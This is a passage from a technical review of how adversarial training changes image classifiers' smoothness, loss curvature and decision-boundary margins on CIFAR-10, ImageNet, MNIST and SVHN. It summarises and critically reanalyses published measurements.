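On CIFAR-10, where training included random crops and flips, adversarial training lowered the estimate by a factor of 16, from 425.7 to 26.2, and TRADES lowered it by a factor of 33. Over the full budget, 425.7 corresponds to a total score change of 13.2, and 26.2 to a change of 0.8. Values are not comparable across datasets because the budgets, image sizes and numbers of classes differ.

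The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps the first preprint's CIFAR-10 figures and adds more training methods and a stronger attack. This multi-targeted attack tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn. It lowers the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network slightly, from 43.5% to 42.1%. All results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. The paper lists two estimates for adversarially trained SVHN networks, 16.5 and 13.0, apparently from separate runs.

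### Exceptions in the same tables

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothness and robust accuracy mostly rise together, with diminishing returns. Some of their comparisons do not fit this pattern. The next table adds networks trained by three methods: a penalty on the loss gradient, a penalty on departures from linearity in the loss, and robust self-training, which here minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case losses.

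| Training method | CIFAR-10 estimate | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet estimate | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Linearity penalty | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| TRADES (β = 1) | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| Robust self-training (λ = 1) | 23.2 | 40.9% | 355 | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |

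On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 give almost equal local Lipschitz estimates, but the TRADES network has twice the robust accuracy. Their accuracies on unaltered images are much closer, at 80.7% for the gradient penalty and 85.0% for TRADES. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network's estimate is 2.4 times the gradient-penalty network's, yet its robust accuracy is 18 percentage points higher. Both gaps in robust accuracy stay about as large under the multi-targeted attack, so a weak attack does not explain them.

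The estimate omits the logit margin, which may explain these exceptions. If two networks are equally steep, the one with larger margins is harder to fool. The estimate also counts changes that cannot affect a prediction. If a perturbation raises all nine scores on Restricted ImageNet by 1, the numerator is 9, but the ranking of the classes stays the same. TRADES does not penalize such shifts, because its second term compares class probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. A mean can also hide a few images around which the network is extremely steep. Yang and colleagues do not report margins or the spread of the estimates, so we cannot tell from their tables which explanation is right.

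The pattern is much more regular when the training method stays the same. Yang and colleagues retrained several networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the local Lipschitz estimate from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. For adversarial training on the same data, dropout raised the estimate from 26.2 to 31.6 and lowered robust accuracy from 43.5% to 43.1%. Their table has eight such comparisons for robust networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the smoother network is more robust in all eight. They write at one point that dropout makes the networks smoother for every method, but their CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training and robust self-training contradict this.

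### How much of the fall is output scale?

Rescaling the logits changes a network's slope but not its predictions. Yang and colleagues' estimates are almost certainly for logits, which have no fixed scale, rather than probabilities. A ratio of 32,229 over a budget of 0.005 is a change of about 161, but a list of probabilities can change by at most 2 in total.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the adversarially trained ones had much smaller maximum logits. They also had a significantly smaller gap between the highest and second-highest logits, which equals the logit margin when the prediction is correct. This gap was most often near zero and seldom above five in the adversarially trained networks.

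Some of the 16-fold fall on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably a change of scale. If, for illustration, the typical margin fell from 10 to 2, scale would account for a factor of 5, and the network would be only about three times smoother relative to its margin. But scale cannot explain the whole fall, because a rescaled copy of the standard network would still have zero robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network has 42.1% under the multi-targeted attack.

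Adversarial training typically produces small logit gaps, but robustness does not require them. Multiplying a robust network's logits by ten would widen every gap and leave its robustness unchanged. The 2021 paper therefore goes too far in describing a small gap as necessary for robustness overall. Within a network, images with larger gaps are more likely to withstand an attack, which fits the bound from the first section.

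Shrinking the logits has two opposing effects on the ImageNet loss gradients. It reduces the slopes of the logits, but it also makes the network less confident, which increases the factor 1 − p on correctly classified images. The loss gradient can therefore become larger. As with the Lipschitz estimates, a change of scale cannot raise true robust accuracy from 0% to 56.2%, as in Swin-B, but how much scale contributed to the 104-fold difference cannot be determined from the published gradient norms.

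A better comparison would use the ratio of logit margin to slope from the first section's guarantee, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also derives. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) comes close to measuring this ratio by dividing the logit gap by the "gradient gap", the size of the difference between two logits' gradients. Adding the same shift to both logits or rescaling them doesn't change the result.

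The gradient gap can shrink because individual gradients become smaller or because they point in more similar directions. According to the paper, adversarial training makes the gradients smaller but does not align them the way label smoothing does. Smaller gradients could partly reflect a change in scale, so this finding alone does not show how the ratio changed. There seems to be no table of the ratio for matched standard and adversarially trained networks, like the one Yang and colleagues provide for the raw estimate. Such a table would show how much of the smoothing is not explained by scale.

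### Jacobian norms after weaker training

In 2018, Finlay and colleagues found a much smaller fall. They measured the largest L2 gradient norm of any single class output, taken from the Jacobian of the network's outputs. The table lists the maximum of this value over all test images, first for standard training and then for adversarial training with L2 perturbations.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
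|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, 9 layers | 2.12 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.34 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | 11.67 → 2.91 | 1.59 → 0.45 |
| ResNeXt, 34 layers | 13.70 → 5.22 | 1.89 → 0.73 |

The norm falls by a factor of 1.3 to 4, and by about 2.6 for ResNeXt on both datasets. Training used a much weaker attack than in the other comparisons, a single gradient step with an L2 budget of 0.01. By comparison, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74. The resulting ResNeXt network resists only very small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, its error under attack at an L2 distance of 0.1 is 13.5%, compared with 54.0% for the standard network, but it still misclassifies 98.3% of the images at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Taking the maximum over images may also make the fall look smaller, because a few images where the network is still steep can keep the maximum high after the network has become much smoother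 around the typical image.

The distances to successful attacks suggest that a change in output scale didn't cause the fall in the Jacobian norm, though it could produce a fall of this size. The median L2 distance needed to fool the CIFAR-10 networks rose by factors of 2.2 to 3.3, similar to the fall in the norm. Rescaling the logits can't explain that increase because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

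Architecture can affect smoothness as much as training does. On CIFAR-10, the standard AllCNN has a lower Jacobian norm than the adversarially trained ResNeXt (2.12 against 5.22), but its error at an L2 distance of 0.1 is 38.1%, nearly three times as high. Comparing the smoothness of different architectures can therefore give the wrong ranking of their robustness.

Even the smoother networks are far steeper than they need to be to fit the data. Finlay and colleagues calculated, using the same norms, that any function fitting the CIFAR-10 training labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.36, so the adversarially trained ResNeXt is at least 14 times steeper than necessary. Additional penalties can reduce some of this excess. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with PGD at the full 8/255 budget,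 and found that Jacobian norms were more concentrated when a Lipschitz penalty on the layers was added to adversarial training.

### Large layer norms in smooth networks

The Lipschitz constant of a network layer is the norm of its weight matrix, which is the most that the layer can stretch a change in its input. If the activation functions do not stretch changes further, the product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. One might therefore expect robust networks to have smaller layer norms.

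Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, instead found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of standard networks. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with three adversarial methods, including PGD training and TRADES, then computed the L∞ norm of every layer. The increase was especially large in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

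The product of layer norms is a very loose upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For the networks that Finlay and colleagues studied, the product was between 10¹² and 10²³, while the largest Jacobian norm they observed on the test images was below 14. The observed norm is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but two mechanisms can make the constant much smaller than the product.

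The product of the layer norms can be much larger than a network's true Lipschitz constant because layers can stretch different directions. Suppose that one layer multiplies its first input by 100 and its second by 0.01, and that the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 100, so the bound is 10,000, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ReLU activations, the gap can be even more extreme. If one layer computes ReLU(kx) and the next multiplies the result by −k and applies ReLU again, the output is always zero, however large k is. Liang and Huang prove more generally that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero.

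Second, a network's steep regions may all lie where there are no data. A ReLU unit that stays at zero throughout the balls around the images adds nothing to the slope there, however large its weights are. Liang and Huang prove that if images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can have perfect robust accuracy at budget ε and an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant.

Layer norms are a poor measure of how smooth a network is around its data, and batch normalisation makes them even harder to compare. It rescales a layer's output to a standard range during training, so multiplying the preceding weights by ten barely changes the function the network computes. Finlay and colleagues point out that several methods based on layer norms leave out this rescaling. Output scale, however, cannot explain the larger norms, because adversarial training tends to make logits smaller.

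### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly measured networks that were not adversarially trained. In 2025 Xu and Sivaranjani applied their certified bounds to a standard MNIST network and a robust one, but they had trained the robust one with a Jacobian penalty instead of adversarial examples. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant directly by constraining the weights.

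For vision-language models, which relate images to text, the closest measurement is in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026). The method repeatedly updates its prompts, the learned inputs that adapt the model to a task, in a loop. After adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, the paper estimates the loop's local Lipschitz constant, because a value below 1 means that the updates converge. The estimate does not measure how much the model's predictions change with the image, and the paper includes no standard model for comparison.

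No published work seems to compare standard and adversarially trained vision-language or language models on the measures in this section. For language models, researchers would first have to choose an input space, because text is discrete. They could measure gradients with respect to the embeddings, but the results would depend on how far apart the model places different words, so a change in embedding scale could look like a change in smoothness.

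## Measured curvature of the loss around data points

The gradient at an image predicts the effect of a perturbation well only if the loss has little curvature nearby. Researchers have found far lower curvature at test images in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, and the curvature often shrinks by a larger factor than the gradient does. Upper bounds computed from the weights of adversarially trained networks can still be enormous.

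### Estimating eigenvalues from gradients

The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, one for each pixel value. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion entries. Computing the whole matrix is rarely practical, but its product with a single direction z takes only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

Power iteration uses Hessian-vector products to find the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random vector z, computes Hz, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round stretches z most along the corresponding eigenvector, so z turns towards that eigenvector and the length of Hz approaches the eigenvalue's absolute value. Removing this component and starting again gives the next eigenvalue.

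In a ReLU network, the measured curvature depends on the step h. Suppose the slope of a score jumps from 1 to 3 at a kink 0.01 away from the image. A step of 0.001 ends before the kink and gives a curvature of zero. A step of 0.02 gives 2/0.02 = 100, and a step of 0.2 gives 10. If instead a kink every 0.01 raises the slope by 0.5, any step much longer than 0.01 gives about 50. A finite step therefore averages over the kinks it crosses. For robustness, the useful steps are about as long as the perturbations an attacker can make.

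The exact Hessian of the loss is not zero in a ReLU network, even though that of the logits is, because the loss is a curved function of the logits. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, use the chain rule to show what remains. With two classes, it has a single nonzero eigenvalue:

p(1 − p)‖∇d‖²

Here p is the probability of the correct class and d is the logit margin. This eigenvalue depends on the network's uncertainty and the square of its logit slope. It does not measure how the slope changes from one linear piece to the next, so a decrease in the exact Hessian may only reflect a decrease in the squared gradient.

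### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used finite differences to compare the curvature of the same network's loss before and after adversarial training. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Fine-tuning made it easier to isolate the effect of adversarial examples than training a second network from scratch would have.

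They then computed all 3,072 eigenvalues at 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists, which they call curvature profiles. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones on both datasets. The paper gives the profiles only as plots, but the axes indicate the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the axis runs up to 4 for the original network and up to 0.06 for the fine-tuned one. The eigenvalues are not normalised, so part of the fall could come from a smaller loss gradient or smaller logits.

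The change in alignment is harder to attribute to scale, because multiplying the loss by a constant would not change the direction of the gradient or the direction of greatest curvature. The alignment between these two directions rose from 0.43 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10. Two random directions in this space would have an alignment of only about 0.02, so even the original network's gradient aligns surprisingly closely with the direction of greatest curvature.

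### Why one gradient step is nearly enough

As the first section noted, a one-step attack such as FGSM works nearly as well as a longer one when the loss is close to linear. If the loss is strongly curved, the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor guide, and an attack that keeps correcting its course, as PGD does, works much better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found both patterns on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one:

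| Attack | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (1 step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, L∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to 20 lowers the original network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points and the fine-tuned network's by only 4.1. Someone who tested only with FGSM, which takes one step, would conclude that the original network had some robustness, when it had almost none.

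The higher alignment probably helps the one-step attack too. The top eigenvector contributes curvature along the gradient in proportion to the square of the alignment. This contribution is roughly 0.18 of the largest eigenvalue before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards. Moving along the gradient therefore captures most of the largest curvature in the fine-tuned network, whereas an attack on the original network has to change direction to reach it. This account is approximate because FGSM follows the signs of the gradient rather than the gradient itself.

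Gradient masking can make both weak and strong attacks fail, so a small gap between them does not prove that the loss is nearly linear. Here the eigenvalue profiles also suggest that it is nearly linear, which makes masking less likely.

Li and Spratling tested how the curvature of the loss relates to the effectiveness of attacks. They define an attack's effectiveness as the rise in loss it causes divided by the rise that 50-step PGD causes. To vary the curvature, they added random noise to the weights of a checkpoint from adversarial training. FGSM and ten-step PGD both became less effective as curvature increased, and FGSM declined much faster. This matters for training because a network trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM can suddenly lose its local linearity and become vulnerable to stronger attacks.

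### Normalised curvature on ImageNet

In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared curvature in three much larger networks, all Swin transformers trained on ImageNet: a standard model, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on unaltered images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. The last two have robust accuracies of 56.2% and 51.6%. Swin uses a smooth activation function, so its exact Hessian does include changes in the slope of the logits.

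| Training | Mean gradient norm (L2) | Mean Hessian norm | Mean normalised curvature | Mean linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 0.00355 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 0.0000186 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.0000082 |

Both robust models have a normalised curvature more than three orders of magnitude below that of the standard model. The standard model's average is imprecise, since the standard deviation across the 3,200 images is about 10⁵, ten times the mean. However, the published histograms show that the whole distribution shifted, so the difference is not due only to a few extreme images.

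Smaller logits could explain some of the fall. Dividing the eigenvalue formula above by the size of the loss gradient, (1 − p)‖∇d‖, leaves p‖∇d‖, so even a network with linear logits would have lower normalised curvature if its logits shrank. But this probably doesn't explain a factor of several thousand. Logits that much smaller would give all 1,000 classes almost the same probability, and the loss would be close to that of random guessing.

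The adversarially trained model has slightly higher measured curvature than the other robust model, 2.17 against 2.15, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The standard deviations are 1.83 and 1.72, and the order reversed when the same researchers used a different sample of 1,000 images and a rougher estimate of the Hessian.

The gradient-penalty model and the adversarially trained model differ clearly only away from the original images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image in a straight line towards the adversarial example found by five-step PGD and recomputed the statistics along the way. The gradient-penalty model's curvature soon spiked relative to the adversarially trained model's, and its loss and gradient also grew faster. This fits how the models were trained, since the penalty applies only at unaltered images while adversarial training also covers points further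 out. The adversarially trained model's gradient also increased substantially, so its loss was not linear along the whole path either.

The last column of the table gives a different measure of linearity. The test takes two randomly perturbed copies of an image within the 4/255 budget, picks a random point on the line between them, and compares the loss there with a linear interpolation of the losses at the two copies. The mean squared error is about 430 times smaller in the adversarially trained model than in the standard one, and less than half that of the gradient-penalty model.

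Squared error depends on the scale of the loss, so its 430-fold fall is not strong evidence of linearity. The error itself fell only 21-fold, while the mean gradient norm fell 93-fold. Relative to its slope, the adversarially trained loss is therefore no closer to linear on this test. Random perturbations mostly miss the few directions in which a standard network is highly curved, whereas the Hessian norm measures the most curved direction. The loss may have become more linear mainly in the directions that attacks use.

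### High curvature bounds in PGD-trained networks

Low curvature at test images does not guarantee low curvature everywhere. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives an upper bound on curvature that holds for every input, and finds that the bound is high for networks trained with PGD. These networks were much simpler than the ones above, with two to four fully connected layers, smooth activations and MNIST digits as inputs. The paper also measures the curvature of the difference between two logits instead of the loss.

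A curvature bound can certify robustness. If the logit difference is m at an image and its curvature never exceeds K, then m, K and the slope at the image give a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary. This guaranteed distance is at most √(2m/K), with equality when the slope is zero, so a high K makes it very small. The next table gives the average L2 distance that Singla and Feizi could guarantee for networks with sigmoid activations. It also includes CROWN, an older certificate that uses bounds on slope. The accuracies are for PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5.

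| Layers | Training | Accuracy under PGD | Guarantee from curvature | Guarantee from CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 76.3% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | PGD | 96.3% | 0.827 | 0.376 |
| 3 | Standard | 85.2% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | PGD | 96.1% | 0.073 | 0.296 |
| 4 | Standard | 83.3% | 0.0045 | 0.195 |
| 4 | PGD | 96.3% | 0.0066 | 0.254 |

PGD training greatly improved the accuracy of the three- and four-layer networks under attack but hardly changed the distance that the curvature bound could guarantee. Neither PGD-trained network had any images certified at a distance of 0.5. The CROWN column shows that this is mainly because the curvature bound is loose. Both methods give valid lower bounds on the same distance, and for the four-layer PGD network CROWN guarantees a distance 39 times as large.

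The curvature bound is loose because it multiplies the norms of the layers, which the previous section showed to be a poor guide to a network's actual slope. It also assumes that every unit is at its most curved. Singla and Feizi compared the bound with the largest eigenvalues they found at test images, taking the maximum for each pair of classes and averaging over the pairs. The following figures are for sigmoid networks trained on examples from their own attack, without any penalty on curvature:

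| Layers | Largest eigenvalue at test images | Upper bound for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 |

For a logit difference of 10, the guaranteed distance is at most 0.008 when the curvature is 343,582. A curvature of 87 would raise this limit to 0.48, if one could prove that it held throughout the region.

A single sigmoid unit can have low curvature at the data and high curvature elsewhere. Suppose the unit computes s(100(x − c)), where s is the sigmoid function. The second derivative of s has a maximum of 0.0962, so the unit's curvature reaches 0.0962 × 100² = 962 near c. At a distance of 0.2 from c, it is only 0.00002. If all the images are at least that far from c, the unit will appear almost perfectly linear when measured at the images, even though the bound of 962 is correct. An attack with a budget below 0.1 would never reach the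 curved region.

The high bounds therefore do not contradict the low measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Singla and Feizi compare PGD-trained networks with networks whose training penalised the bound, and do not suggest that PGD makes a network more curved than standard training does. Their results show that PGD training gives little control over curvature across the whole input space, at least in these small networks. Measurements at 100 or 3,200 images can't rule out highly curved regions just beyond the points measured.

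### Curvature during long adversarial training

Curvature also changes during adversarial training. In long runs, robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, but on test images it usually peaks around the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Li and Spratling tracked the sum of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues (in absolute value) over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and found that curvature increased as robust overfitting set in.

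They propose a feedback loop as part of the explanation. As the loss becomes more curved, the attack used in training finds weaker adversarial examples. Weaker examples put less pressure on the network to keep its gradients small, so the loss can become still more curved. To test this effect, they weakened perturbations from 20-step PGD by either shrinking them or reversing the signs of up to half their entries. After one epoch of training, the loss was more curved for networks trained on weaker examples. The experiment with noisy weights described earlier supports the other part of the loop, in which high curvature weakens the attack.

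These experiments make the loop plausible but do not show that it causes the decline in test robustness. Li and Spratling attribute robust overfitting to the part of training that lowers the loss on unaltered images, and argue that rising curvature makes the overfitting worse. They leave open why lowering that loss would cause overfitting.

The next table puts the increase in perspective with their final measurements, which give the AutoAttack accuracy of a smaller ResNet-18 network at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. It includes three penalties that the researchers added to adversarial training. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the gradients at an image and at a random neighbour. CURE is the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Consistency penalises differences between the predictions for attacked versions of two random augmentations of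 an image.

| Training | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.6% | 0.0% | 17.22 |
| Adversarial (10-step PGD) | 46.5% | 40.4% | 0.117 |
| Adversarial + GradAlign | 45.0% | 39.0% | 0.063 |
| Adversarial + CURE | 46.2% | 42.4% | 0.020 |
| Adversarial + Consistency | 48.1% | 47.7% | 0.026 |

Even after overfitting, the adversarially trained network has 147 times less curvature than the standard one. Much of this factor may be the squared slope from the eigenvalue formula, since these are exact Hessians of ReLU networks and the L1 norm of the gradient was also 8.9 times smaller, which gives 79 when squared. Li and Spratling checked that the Hessian tracks changes in curvature during training, and it followed the same trend as a direct comparison of neighbouring gradients and as the Hessian of a similar network with smooth activations.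 This check supports the reported rise in curvature more than it supports the 147-fold difference.

Among the adversarially trained networks, those with lower curvature were not always more robust. Adding GradAlign to adversarial training nearly halved the final curvature but made the final network slightly less robust. CURE produced lower curvature than Consistency, but its final robust accuracy was 5.3 percentage points lower.

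### Straight paths through a network's representations

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) uses "curvature" for a different quantity, which describes how a network's internal representation moves as it processes the frames of a video. The paper draws an arrow from each frame's representation to the next and defines curvature as the average angle between successive arrows. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their standard counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the raw pixels. In segmentation models, which label every pixel, adversarial training made little difference.

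This angle describes the response to natural motion, while the input Hessian describes the response to any small change in a single image, including changes that no video would contain. The two measures can therefore differ. For example, a representation that is a linear function of the pixels has an input Hessian of zero, but a video that follows a curved path in pixel space will generally follow a curved path in that representation too. Harrington and colleagues also found that robust networks do not always straighten these paths. VOneNet, a network whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, is reported to resist attacks better than a standard convolutional network, but its later layers made the paths more curved than they were in the input.

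## Measured distances to the decision boundary

Robustness depends on the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, called the input margin, whereas gradients and curvature describe how the loss changes around the image. Adversarial training increases the input margin severalfold on average, but many images stay close to the boundary, and the distance to the boundary increases much more in some directions than in others.

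### Estimating the input margin

Researchers estimate the input margin with minimum-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool, which have no fixed budget. DeepFool starts by treating the network as linear around the image. If it were linear, the distance to the boundary with class j would be

(z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖q

where z_c and z_j are the logits of the correct class and class j. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, then repeats the calculation from the new point until the prediction changes. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) works similarly but biases each step towards the original image.

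The size of the perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound on the input margin, since the attack may have missed a smaller one. A certificate gives a lower bound, but this bound is often loose, so the gap between the two can be wide.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, checked how close FAB comes to the smallest perturbation. In the L2 norm, the line from an image to the closest boundary point must be parallel to the gradient of the logit margin at that point. The points FAB found roughly satisfied this condition for over 90% of correctly classified images. In the L∞ norm, FAB found good points for about 85% of them, but it needed 100 iterations. Even these points are only locally closest, so another part of the boundary may be nearer.

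A first-order estimate is faster to compute because it uses the formula above only once, at the original image. It can overestimate the distance to the boundary if the logit margin falls more steeply further from the image, and it can also be far too small. If the logit margin is 10 + sin(1000x), the estimate at x = 0 is 0.01, although the logit margin never reaches zero and so there is no boundary.

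### Average margins and whole distributions

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* (Liu and Chan, 2022) uses the first-order estimate to compare standard and adversarially trained networks. Liu and Chan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected one on MNIST. For adversarial training, they used L∞ budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images and the mean and standard deviation of the L2 margin.

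| Dataset, weight decay | Standard: accuracy | Standard: margin | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 55.8% | 0.41 ± 0.32 | 34.7% | 1.22 ± 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 82.1% | 0.30 ± 0.21 | 60.3% | 1.09 ± 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83.0% | 0.23 ± 0.17 | 63.6% | 1.03 ± 0.78 |
| MNIST, 0.01 | 96.5% | 1.31 ± 0.67 | 97.7% | 2.27 ± 1.07 |
| MNIST, 0.001 | 98.4% | 1.12 ± 0.53 | 98.7% | 2.34 ± 0.94 |
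| MNIST, 0.0001 | 98.3% | 0.79 ± 0.36 | 99.0% | 2.13 ± 0.77 |

Adversarial training raised the mean margin by a factor of 3.0 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 to 2.7 on MNIST. The largest mean on CIFAR-10, 1.22, belongs to the least accurate network. Liu and Chan plot margins only for correctly classified images and appear to average over the same images, so this mean covers only about a third of the test set. If misclassified images are given a margin of zero, the network's mean falls to 0.42, while that of the network with 63.6% accuracy falls only to 0.65.

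The mean also gives little information about the images nearest the boundary. The network with 63.6% accuracy has a robust accuracy of 32.6% against PGD at its training budget, so an attack within that budget can make it misclassify nearly half of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

Robust accuracy at several budgets gives a fuller picture, because the accuracy at each budget is roughly the share of images with a larger margin. Xu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at five L∞ budgets on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Subtracting each result from the one before gives the share of test images in each range:

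| L∞ margin | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without attack | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| Below 2/255 | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| 8/255 to 12/255 | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| 12/255 to 16/255 | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Above 16/255 | 16.1% | 21.6% |

Some margins may be smaller than those in the table because AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations. For a standard network, such as the original ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, almost every image would be in the first three rows.

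The mean margin is about 8.6/255 for TRADES and 8.3/255 for ordinary adversarial training, counting misclassified images as zero and capping margins at 16/255. TRADES has the higher mean because more of its images have very large margins. However, it misclassifies more images, and slightly more of its images are either misclassified or within 4/255 of the boundary (29.3% against 28.8%).

### Margins at different frequencies

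*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) measured margins separately for coarse and fine image patterns. It used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The paper grouped neighbouring frequencies into blocks and ran a version of DeepFool that could change only one block at a time. The estimated margin for each block is the L2 size of the smallest perturbation this version found.

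Standard networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies. Adversarial training with L2 perturbations made the margins much larger overall, and they grew most at high frequencies on all three datasets. The results appear only as plots, so the exact factors by which they grew are not available.

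The training attacks do not directly explain the increase in high-frequency margin. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations, so resisting them required no increase there.

A change in features is a better explanation, since altering a pattern cannot fool a network that doesn't use it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the link between features and margins on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the classes differed in only one direction. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 12.4 across all the others combined. They also swapped the low and high frequencies of real images before training. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely swapped too, so it came from the data and not just the architecture.

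A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed was almost insensitive to high frequencies, but its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 percentage points lower. A standard network classified just 27.45% of the filtered test images correctly, which shows how much it relied on high frequencies. Adversarial training similarly increases high-frequency margins, which suggests that the robust network has stopped using some of these features. A large margin doesn't prove this, because the network could also be using a pattern that differs greatly between the classes.

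Losing these features probably explains only part of the decrease in accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the same architecture, DenseNet-121, from 93.0% to 82.9%, a much larger drop than filtering caused.

A second artificial dataset suggests how low-frequency perturbations could change a network's use of high-frequency features. A network could separate the dataset's classes by a small shift in one direction or by a large alternating pattern in another. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slightly increased the shift, the network abruptly switched from using the alternating pattern to using the shift. Its margin changed drastically in the direction of the alternating pattern, although the training points had moved only in the direction of the shift.

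The boundary can also move locally. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 after replacing 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial examples. The boundary moved much further from those images in the original adversarial direction, but it changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and accuracy stayed at 90%. Larger margins for some images therefore do not always mean that the network has stopped using a feature for all images.

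### Excess margin and the cost in accuracy

A margin can also be larger than robustness requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training pushes the boundary unnecessarily far in certain adversarial directions, which reduces accuracy. Suppose a cat image needs a margin of 8 units and dog images begin 20 units away in some direction. Moving the boundary from 3 units to 10 makes the cat image robust. Moving it to 25 would misclassify some dog images as cats without making the cat image any more robust to perturbations of up to 8 units.

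Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reduced the excess by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. This noticeably improved accuracy without reducing robustness, so at least part of the loss in accuracy seems avoidable. This is consistent with the wide separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

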